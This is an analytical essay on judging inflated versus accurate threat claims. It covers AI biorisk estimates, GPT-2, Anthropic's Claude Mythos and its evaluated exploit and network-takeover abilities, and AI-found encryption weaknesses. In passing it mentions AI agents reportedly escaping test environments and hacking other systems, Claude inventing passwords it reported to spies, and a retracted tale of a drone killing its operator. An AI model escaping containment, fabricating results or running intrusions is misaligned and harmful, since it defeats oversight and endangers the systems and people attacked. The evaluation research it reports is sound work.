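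### From a test result to a risk

Even if a future trial finds a large effect, researchers would still need to estimate how much more likely an attack would become. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organization GovAI, tried to estimate this for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He estimated how many people there are at each level of training, what share of them could make the virus, what share the authorities would catch or stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack would be to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

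He then supposed that AI let an extra 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Without other precautions, the chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent a year to about 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. His 90 percent range for the 1 percent figure runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, so its low end equals his central estimate for a world without such AI.

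Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, which rose from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent. The agreement is reassuring, but the reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen.

The Active Site trial found nothing like a gain of 10 percentage points. For the core tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.3, which would raise a success rate of 6.6 percent by only about two points. Those tasks were also easier than making influenza. By Righetti's own measure, the models of mid-2025 were well short of the level that would justify the most serious warnings. A trial that found 25 percent success with AI and 5 percent without it would support such warnings much more strongly, even though three-quarters of the people with AI would still have failed.

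The most uncertain number in the calculation is probably the share of people who would try. Righetti guessed that each year about 3 in every 100 million science and engineering graduates with the ability would make an attempt, and that this share would double if AI made it easier. There have been too few attacks to check the guess, but doubling it would double the estimated risk from that group. Better laboratory trials wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because they measure only whether people are able to make a virus.

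## AI models withheld as too dangerous, GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a program that wrote text, because it thought the model could do serious harm. Anthropic did the same in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Critics accused both companies of using fear as advertising. GPT-2 turned out to be mostly harmless, and people have cited it ever since as a reason to ignore such warnings. Anthropic had much better evidence for its warning than OpenAI did, but some commentators made claims that went well beyond it.

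### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for several paragraphs in passable English. Its most famous sample was a news story about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and OpenAI disclosed that the sample took ten tries.

In its announcement of GPT-2, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications," such as mass-producing misleading news, spam and abuse, or impersonating others online. It did not predict a disaster. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and noted that other researchers could build the same thing. The phrase "too dangerous to release" appeared mostly in headlines, including one in *The Guardian*.

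OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), at once and larger ones in May and August. The full version, with 1.5 billion, followed on November 5. In the meantime, researchers at Cornell found that readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the model. By August, two young computer scientists from Brown University had built and published their own copy with about $50,000 of computing.

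GPT-2 did have the ability that worried OpenAI. In October 2019, a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used it to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. He submitted 1,001 of them to a government website, where they made up more than half of all comments. People who tried to distinguish them from human comments did no better than guessing.

No large wave of abuse came to light after OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. Some misuse probably went unnoticed, because machine-written text is hard to recognize. But OpenAI's caution can't explain the lack of visible harm once anyone could download the model. A likelier explanation is that people who wanted false text could already get plenty of it cheaply, as skeptics later argued about election fakes.

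GPT-2 was therefore a false alarm, but a weak example of threat inflation. OpenAI acknowledged its uncertainty, looked for harm and released the model when it found little. The headlines overstated OpenAI's certainty, and people remember the headlines. One reader, commenting on the April 2026 essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* at Schneier on Security, called Anthropic's warning "pure marketing hype" and OpenAI's claim about GPT-2 "nearly identical." The comparison has some basis, since Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. But Anthropic described what its model had already done, whereas OpenAI had mostly described what people might do with its model.

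### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

In its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other AI developers to have similar models soon and wrote that the consequences "could be severe."

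The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. It called this program Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

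Anthropic worded one of its main claims carelessly. It wrote that the thousands of flaws included "some in every major operating system and web browser." Further down, it referred to thousands of flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser," which a reader could easily take to mean thousands in each.

Anthropic had shown that the model could find flaws and build exploits, which are ways of using a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. Others claimed much more than Anthropic had. According to Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that if the model became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organization and country could hack "any major infrastructure system." But besides having an exploit, an attacker who wants to shut down a power grid must get into the right network, avoid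 detection and understand the equipment.

### The charge that it was marketing

Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent can check them. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. Anthropic also stood to earn money from the model, because Glasswing's members would have to pay for it once their free credits ran out.

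The *Financial Times* report may well be right, and if so, danger was not Anthropic's only reason for waiting. But a company can be short of computers and also have a dangerous model. American officials had the same motives for accusing the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk as over yellow rain, and only the Sverdlovsk accusation was true. Testing Anthropic's claims means examining what the model could do, which quite a few people had done by December 2026.

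### Small models and the famous flaws

Many skeptics relied on an experiment by AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. Fort describes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* how AISLE gave small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download, the relevant pieces of code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models it tried identified the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model explained it fully, but another classified the code as sound.

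Critics, including a reader of Newport's blog, answered that AISLE had done the hardest part for the models by handing them the right code. The reader quoted AISLE's admission that its results were an upper bound on what the models could do alone. An attacker has to find the few hundred lines that matter among the millions in an operating system. Fort replies that a well-designed system would narrow the search automatically, but the experiment did not test that.

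Two days after the announcement, AISLE published a further test that weakened its case. Someone had noticed that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after programmers had fixed it. AISLE ran each of six models three times on the broken code and three times on the repaired code. The models flagged the broken code in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18.

A warning from these models therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If one piece of code in a hundred had a serious flaw, only about one warning in 67 would be right. The models would probably do better on ordinary code, because a repaired function looks almost the same as a broken one. One of the six made no mistakes, but for most of them, recognizing the flaw was much weaker evidence of skill than it first seemed.

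Other replications used stronger models. The security company Vidoc gave a free coding tool to two publicly sold models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that the security engineer Niels Provos built software to direct publicly sold models and used it to replicate findings like those from Mythos. These tests show that public models were not far behind Mythos at finding flaws, though anyone repeating a published discovery has the advantage of knowing a flaw exists.

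AISLE's work on flaws nobody had found before is better evidence for its argument. Fort reports that AISLE has found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025. In a later post, AISLE credited itself and Anthropic with three published FreeBSD flaws each in the same release cycle. AISLE has an obvious interest in this comparison, but outsiders can check it against the public record.

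The skeptics also made one experiment look like several. Newport listed a report by the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and then listed Fort's experiment as a separate "similar" finding, but both referred to the same test by AISLE. He also cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who, according to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, had relied on AISLE too. Newspapers and officials had done much the same with anonymous claims about hackers in the power grid.

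### A practice network with no defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

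AISI later received a newer version, which completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second network, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. These rates are rough because each is based on only ten attempts, but going from no complete takeovers to several is a real change.

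The practice networks were easier to attack than most real ones. They had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker must first gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones. This is far less than "any major infrastructure system," though many hospitals, schools and small businesses have weak defenses.

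AISI's results are strong evidence that Mythos was not only hype. They also show how quickly reasonable skepticism can become outdated. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, written before Mythos, Schneier said that early attempts to have an AI break into a network on its own had produced results that "aren't great." That was fair at the time, and he also predicted that AI would get better at it.

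### One flaw in curl

The least impressive result for Mythos came from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in almost every phone, car and television. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) and an earlier post by Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describe how someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's code and sent him the report. The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Curl's developers accepted one, which they rated low in severity. They judged three to be false positives and the fifth an ordinary bug with no effect on security. Some accounts report four false positives, which slightly understates the model's performance because the ordinary bug was real.

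Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing." He saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier AI tools, which had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl. But he added that curl was only one program and that Mythos might do better on others. He also thought all modern AI models were now good at finding flaws, and that any project that hadn't used them would probably find a huge number if it did.

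Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that the earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos would have found. This can't be the whole explanation, because curl still had many flaws, and a single scan by a strong model evidently misses many of them. Within weeks, curl's developers had twelve confirmed flaws waiting for the next release, only one of them from the Mythos scan, and by November they had confirmed 81 for the year.

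### How often was the model wrong?

In an essay on Schneier's blog, Schneier and David Lie asked how often Mythos reported flaws that did not exist. They compared Anthropic's announcement to "a highlight reel," but they thought the company was trying to act responsibly and did not accuse it of lying. The answer matters because if most reports were wrong, experts would still have to sort through them, and an amateur attacker would gain much less.

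The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on May 22, reported that Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in free software as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, most of them from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4 percent) deserved the high or critical rating.

Few of the 1,752 reported flaws that were checked were false alarms, but the model rated a fairly large share of the real ones too severely. Only 69 percent of the real flaws kept a high or critical rating. In April, Anthropic had reported that contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 cases. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the earlier one made the model's ratings look more accurate than they were. Anthropic also did not explain how it had chosen which 1,752 flaws to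 check first.

The rate varies a lot from one program to another. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl's developers 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November. Anthropic does not seem to reveal which model the service uses. The developers agreed that 41 of the reports described real problems but counted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, partly because they had recently become stricter about what counts. Stenberg found the reports good but "way too eager" to call something a vulnerability.

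False reports of security flaws waste defenders' time because someone has to read each one. Attackers can tolerate more of them, since they need only one flaw that works and can test each by trying to exploit it. A model that is good at building exploits can run these tests itself, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos makes fewer false reports than earlier models.

### More flaws, and more money spent looking for them

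Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws that 21 large organizations recorded each month. The number was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The rise coincides with Project Glasswing, so it looks like good evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws.

But Glasswing also included up to $100 million in free use of the model. An organization that spends three times as much on looking for flaws may find three times as many, even if the model is no better. Mozilla provides the closest thing to a direct comparison. While testing Mythos, it fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Effort alone probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference, but Anthropic's account does not include what Mozilla spent in either case. A proper test would give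 both models the same code and budget.

Epoch AI had much firmer evidence about building exploits. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured this skill, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good would have arrived in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Some people had thought the two models equal because AISI and others had first tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing's members received.

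Much of the jump came from four of the tests. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others, while AISI built the fourth. Anthropic's involvement doesn't mean the tests favored Claude, but it is a reason to give AISI's result the most weight. Newport had called Mythos an incremental improvement because its score on one well-known test had risen only from 66.6 to 83.1 percent. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly reached the highest meaningful score on that test, in which case the test could no longer show a large difference between them.

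Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding flaws and building exploits. Epoch AI's overall judgment, which seems right, is that the model was a large advance in building exploits, but it is unclear how much better it was at finding flaws for the same money.

### Why "others can do it too" is not a reassurance

Skeptics pointed out that cheaper models could find the same flaws, which was a good argument against Mythos being unique but didn't show that it was safe. If a free model can find serious flaws in an operating system, anybody can use it for that, and no company can withdraw it. Taken at face value, AISLE's results mean that the danger was more widespread than Anthropic had suggested.

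Whether a model is unique matters for the decision to withhold it, because that decision should depend on the model's marginal risk. Suppose that 45 out of 100 hostile groups could break into a hospital with Mythos. If 40 of them could also do it with public models, withholding Mythos would stop only 5, and the hospital would still have to defend itself against the other 40. If only 5 could do it with public models, withholding Mythos would stop 40.

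AISLE drew a similar conclusion about defense. Fort worried that treating Mythos as one of a kind would discourage organizations from using tools they could already get. Anthropic had never claimed it would stay ahead for long, and wrote in its May update that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws. The objection to treating Mythos as unique therefore applied more to the news coverage than to what Anthropic had written.

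A better argument for skeptics would have been that something other than ability was holding attackers back, such as a lack of motive or the fear of getting caught. This would follow if public models had been able to do all this for months and attacks had not increased. But AISLE had not shown that small models could carry out an attack from start to finish, and by late 2026 there was good reason to think that attacks were increasing.

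### What happened after the wider release

On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos. It released such a model eighteen days later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public version, Claude Fable 5, uses the same underlying model as a restricted version called Mythos 5, but a filter sends requests about certain cybersecurity topics to a weaker model, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. By then Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, and they could use Mythos 5 with some filters off.

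Ordinary customers did not get the abilities that Anthropic had warned about in April unless they could get past the filters. The lack of an immediate disaster after June is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous those abilities are. The short gap between the two statements is a better reason to want outsiders to test the filters than to conclude that the company had been bluffing.

Reported attacks using AI did become more common. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 177 for 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 80 for all of 2025. AI reportedly carried out some of the attack itself in 79 of the 177, compared with 13 of the 80. The site warns that it counts published reports, and journalists were paying much more attention to the subject in 2026.

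Stronger evidence came from the people who respond to break-ins. CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks on federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure by hackers using AI agents, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. The hackers used ready-made tools such as Artex and Cairn, which turn a goal described in words into a series of attacks. CISA saw faster attacks on a larger scale, but no new tactics. Private firms that help victims told Reuters they were seeing 30 to 100 percent more breaches than a year earlier. *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that American officials think hackers affiliated with China, using AI, were most likely behind recent break-ins at the CIA and the FBI.

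None of these accounts connects the attacks to Mythos. CISA named the tools but not the models that run them, so the public record doesn't show whether withholding Mythos prevented anything. The attacks offer support to both sides in the April dispute. Attackers managed without Anthropic's restricted model, as the skeptics would have expected, and powerful hacking tools spread within months, as Anthropic had predicted. Reuters also reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

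Some of the alarm that autumn was mistaken. Within six days in November, Microsoft's office software failed around the world, the government grounded every flight in the United States, customers of two large banks could not reach their money and the National Security Agency's internal network went down. Many people assumed hackers were responsible. But Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* that no company or agency called any of these failures an attack. Microsoft traced its failure to a faulty update from July, and the transportation secretary blamed a contractor replacing copper wiring.

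VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* that most of the failures seemed to come from efforts to secure systems against future attacks. If so, the warnings caused some of the disruption. These efforts may explain some of the failures, but they are a poor explanation for the grounded flights if the wiring was to blame.

The number of known software flaws is also a poor measure of the danger. It passed 100,000 for the year in November, more than double the total for 2025, but the number that most urgently needed fixing had hardly grown. Attackers were getting faster, though by less than some people feared. The journalist Nicole Perlroth wrote that they now typically exploited flaws a week before a fix existed. The security company VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation had fallen from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first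 half of 2026. Anthropic had found that Mythos could write an exploit for one published Windows flaw in 31 minutes, so most attackers were still far slower than the technology allowed.

By early December, the public evidence supported Anthropic's warning of more frequent attacks better than its warning of more destructive ones. VandeHei and Allen spoke to more than 50 leaders in government and business, most of them unnamed, who all expected constant and highly disruptive attacks over the next 18 months. The investment firm Bridgewater put the chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year at one in three.

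## Which signs separate inflated claims from accurate ones

A sign helps separate inflated claims from accurate ones only if it is more common in one group than in the other. People who distrust a warning tend to look at whether the person giving it stands to profit, the evidence is secret, the scenario is lurid or the number is suspiciously round. All of these signs appeared both in false alarms and in warnings that proved right.

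Here are eleven claims side by side, with what their supporters had measured and how each turned out.

| Claim | Step measured | Baseline | Who could check | Claimant's interest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile gap, 1957–61 | Test flights | Missiles the United States had scheduled, against missiles the Soviets might build | Agencies with secret files | Air Force budget, 1960 election | Inflated: 4 missiles in mid-1961 |
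| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1980 | Deaths, with the cause in dispute | Natural outbreaks from tainted meat | No outsider until 1992 | Showing that Moscow broke treaties | True |
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Traces of poison, mostly from one laboratory | Assumption that the poisons were not natural there | Laboratories with samples | Same as for Sverdlovsk | No good evidence |
| "Cyber Pearl Harbor," since 1991 | Break-ins, theft, wiped office computers | Rarely any | Mostly officials | Budgets and contracts | Inflated on speed, scale and deaths |
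| Iraq's aluminum tubes, 2001–03 | Purchase of tubes that could fit a centrifuge | Rocket tubes, which the CIA dismissed | Energy Department, later inspectors | Case for war | False |
| GPT-2 could help people mass-produce abuse, 2019 | Fluent text | Little | Few people, then anyone | Publicity | False alarm, stated with doubt |
| Chatbots help amateurs make biological weapons, since 2023 | Advice, then test scores, then harmless laboratory work | None at first, later the internet | Researchers who run trials | Varied | Unsettled |
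| AI fakes would decide elections in 2024 | Cheap, convincing fakes | Older falsehoods, which few people read | Anyone, for public fakes | No single claimant | No good evidence that they did |
| AI drives 80 percent of ransomware, 2025 | Whether a gang had the label "AI-enabled" | None | Anyone who read the paper | Two authors' employer sold security software | Unsupported and withdrawn |
| Chinese spies used Claude for most of a campaign, 2025 | Break-ins and AI's share of the work | None | Anthropic | Sales, but also embarrassment | Credible, and similar cases followed |
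| Claude Mythos surpasses nearly all human hackers, 2026 | Working exploits | Earlier models, human experts | Partners, AISI, software developers | Publicity and sales | Mostly right about exploits, less clear about finding flaws |

Judged by the evidence available at the time, six of these claims were inflated: the missile gap, yellow rain, the cyber Pearl Harbor, the aluminum tubes, the election forecast and the ransomware figure. Three were broadly accurate (Sverdlovsk, the espionage campaign and Mythos), though Anthropic is still the only source of evidence for what Claude did in the espionage campaign. GPT-2 and the biology claim don't fit neatly in either group.

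These cases are few and hand-picked. Commissions and historians study a false alarm that helps start a war, while a warning that somebody quietly acts on may leave no record, so famous cases probably include too many failures. Anyone who sorts the cases also knows how each one ended, which can affect how they sort them. Counting the cases is practice in reasoning about signs, but it can't show how common any sign is among warnings in general.

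### Signs that appear on both sides

In these cases, knowing whether the claimant had a stake in the claim barely helps separate inflated claims from accurate ones. Claimants had a clear stake in five of the six inflated claims and all three accurate ones. With so few cases, it is sensible to add two imaginary ones to each group, one with a stake and one without, so that a single new case can't overturn a proportion of 0 or 100 percent. A stake then appears in 6 of 8 inflated claims (75 percent) and 4 of 5 accurate ones (80 percent), which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.75 divided by 0.80, or about 0.94. Someone who thought a claim had a 50 percent chance of being inflated should lower that to 48 percent after learning that the claimant would profit.

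The people who know most about a danger usually work on it for a living, so they often have a stake in claims about it. Knowing their stake helps readers guess what they might leave out. It also gives readers more reason to believe admissions that hurt the person making them, such as Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had invented some of the passwords it reported to the spies.

Secrecy is even less useful as a warning sign. Important evidence was secret in four of the six inflated claims and all three accurate ones. The same method gives a ratio of about 0.78, so in this sample secrecy was slight evidence that a claim was accurate. Real dangers often justify secrecy. For example, publishing a software flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers.

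Vivid scenarios accompany both inflated and accurate claims. In the September 2002 interview in which Condoleezza Rice misdescribed the tubes, she said she did not want the smoking gun to be "a mushroom cloud." But the first press account to get the main accusation about Sverdlovsk right also described an explosion and about a thousand deaths, when the leak was silent and is known to have killed fewer than a hundred people. A reader who dismissed the story because of its lurid details would have missed a true accusation. It is better to set such details aside and look at the evidence that is left.

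A figure's credibility depends on whether someone can trace it back to a count of the thing it describes. The figure of 250,000 intrusions at the Pentagon failed this test because most of it was a guess. Roundness is a less reliable sign. People choose round numbers when they have nothing better, and analysts admitted that their figure of 500 Soviet missiles was arbitrary. But the ransomware paper's worthless figure was a precise 80.83 percent, and the vague claim that Mythos found "thousands" of flaws was roughly right.

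Worst-case reasoning is harder to judge because careful people use it too. The State Department's intelligence bureau used it openly in 1961, as did Anthropic when it strengthened the safeguards on Mythos 5.1. A reader should check whether the original is labeled "worst case" and whether that label still appears in the version that reached the public.

### What did set the inflated claims apart

A better sign is that supporters of a claim treat evidence against it as evidence for it. CIA analysts took Iraq's correct explanation of the tubes as a cover story. The Air Force attributed the failure to find missiles to Soviet secrecy, American officials said the pollen in yellow rain was part of the weapon, and Clarke and Knake thought Russia was saving its best cyber weapons. This sign appears in four of the six inflated claims and none of the three accurate ones. After adding the imaginary cases,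 the proportions are 5 of 8 and 1 of 5, for a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. A claim that started with a 50 percent chance of being inflated would have a 76 percent chance if it showed this sign.

Even this result is fragile, because one debatable case changes it substantially. Washington arguably did the same thing over Sverdlovsk when it rejected the tainted-meat story, which really was a cover story. If that counts, the sign appears in one of the three accurate claims, the ratio drops to about 1.6, and the 76 percent falls to 61. The useful distinction is that the leak theory made predictions that could have failed, and nobody had to explain away the results.

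The inflated claims also went further beyond what anyone had measured. In all six, people had evidence for an early step and made a confident claim about a later one. In one case, the evidence was that a missile had flown, and the claim was about hundreds of missiles in the field. The accurate claims stayed closer to things that had already happened, such as deaths, successful hacks and working exploits. This comparison is partly circular, because claiming more than the evidence supports is close to the definition of inflation. It is still useful because a reader can check for such a gap before knowing whether the claim will prove true.

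A claim with a gap in its evidence lacks support, but it may still be true. Anthropic's early warning about less skilled attackers had such a gap, and later cases gave it some support.

Multiplying the ratios for several signs works only if the signs are independent, and they seldom are. A government agency that keeps its evidence secret usually has a budget to defend as well, so a reader learns little more from finding both signs than from finding one.

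### Questions for a warning and for a dismissal

The signs that worked best suggest questions to ask about a new claim. The same questions, turned around, apply to people who dismiss it.

| Ask of a warning | Ask of a dismissal |
|---|---|
| What exactly does it claim will happen, to whom and by when? | What exactly does it deny: the ability, the intent or the size of the harm? |
| Which step did somebody measure? | Does the doubt concern a step that attackers actually need? |
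| Compared with what? | If older tools can do the same, is the new one safe, or is the danger already here? |
| Under what test conditions, and did they survive into the headline? | Could the test have detected an effect, and did "no significant difference" become "no effect"? |
| What result would count against it? | What result would change the skeptic's mind? |
| Who independent has looked? | Do the skeptics have separate evidence, or do they all cite the same test? |
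| Which model, and when? | Does anyone still use the model that gave the reassuring result? |

These questions are for finding what a claim is missing, and adding up the answers into a score would be a mistake. In 1982 the Sverdlovsk accusation would have scored poorly on independent checking, but it was true. A score would also hide how much more some answers matter than others. A claim that gives a precise date and names a model is still poorly supported if nobody has measured any of its steps.

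Test conditions can disappear completely as a story spreads. In 2023 an American Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told a conference about a simulated test in which an AI drone killed its operator because he was getting in the way of its mission. Doctorow (2023), in *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, quotes a correction from the conference's organizer, the Royal Aeronautical Society, which said that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Doctorow notes that the story got far more attention than the retraction. Anyone who had asked which system the Air Force tested, and how many times, would have found that there was no test. The thought experiment could still point to a real problem in how people give AI systems goals, but it was not evidence that a drone had behaved this way.

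Skeptics fail the question about dates more often. On December 1, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post whose title made an unusually strong claim, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC published it because of a new result from the AI Security Institute. Two models had solved the hardest practice network the institute had built, in which nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. The institute's results for Mythos Preview were still accurate for that older model, but anyone who quoted them as the limit of what AI could do would have been out of date.

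### Two earlier frameworks

Adam Thierer proposed a different way to examine alarming claims in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). Thierer worked at the Mercatus Center, as Brito and Watkins did, and wrote mainly about fears for children's safety, privacy and security online. He argues that panics arise because older generations distrust what younger ones enjoy, bad news attracts an audience, companies promote fears that help them or hurt a rival, and people tend to think others are more easily influenced by media than they are. He asks policymakers to define the harm, consider a rule's drawbacks, look for lighter remedies such as education, and check afterwards whether the policy worked.

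Thierer's explanation shows well how a panic can spread without much evidence, but most of the causes he lists would also be present if the danger were real. Journalists report true bad news too, and companies also sell protection against real threats. These causes therefore share the weakness of the claimant's interest as a sign, because their likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. He also says much less about why people ignore real dangers. His advice on remedies does fill a gap, since the questions above help readers judge a claim but not decide what to do about it.

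Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues came closer to measuring danger in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper about open models, which anyone can download and run. Their framework has six steps: identify the threat, estimate the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defenses, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the assumptions. They applied it to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most of the research was too incomplete to show how much risk open models added.

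This would have caught many of the mistakes in the table. Neither the classroom exercise with chatbots and pandemics nor the ransomware figure had a baseline. The framework also covers defenses more directly than the seven questions do. But it is meant for assessing a risk, so it doesn't cover how the assessment is then presented to the public. A study that passed all six steps could still get a headline that leaves out the word "could."

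Marginal risk estimates can also understate the total increase in risk if people keep moving the baseline. Suppose each new model raises the chance of some attack by 20 percent over the previous model. Every release looks like a modest change, but after ten of them the chance is about 6.2 times the original. A fair comparison needs two baselines, one for the tools people can already use and one fixed at an earlier date.

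### An encryption warning that outsiders can't check

These signs are easiest to apply once the evidence is public. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made a claim whose evidence was still secret.

The claim concerns public-key cryptography, which lets computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret and verify each other's identity. Most of it relies either on RSA, which would fail if someone could quickly factor very large numbers, or on elliptic curves, whose security depends on a different mathematical problem. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so governments and companies have been moving to "post-quantum" algorithms, many of them based on mathematical structures called lattices.

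On Monday, November 30, a false rumor spread that unreleased AI research had cracked RSA, and people online told each other to fill water jugs and print their documents. Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI* that Anthropic stayed silent until it published a paper that evening. The paper described a theoretical attack on lattices and had nothing to do with RSA. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that outside cryptographers found the paper interesting but saw no threat to encryption in use.

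Two days later the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had told them of separate findings that affected "some cryptography currently in use." In their joint statement, the agencies judged that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat." But in its own press release the same day, the NSA called the findings, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told the owners of classified networks to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning was "quite rare."

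The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. But they can both be right, because adversaries can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose it takes 5 years to replace the encryption on a military network, and its messages must stay secret for 20 years. An attack that becomes practical within the next 25 years would expose some of them. The same attack may not matter at all to someone buying shoes online.

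Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that the findings came from the two companies. Their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, did not affect the main American post-quantum standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public." They moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries.

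### What others confirmed and guessed

The strongest outside support came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, who told reporters that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. Whitehouse said the agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, so the British confirmation may not be fully independent.

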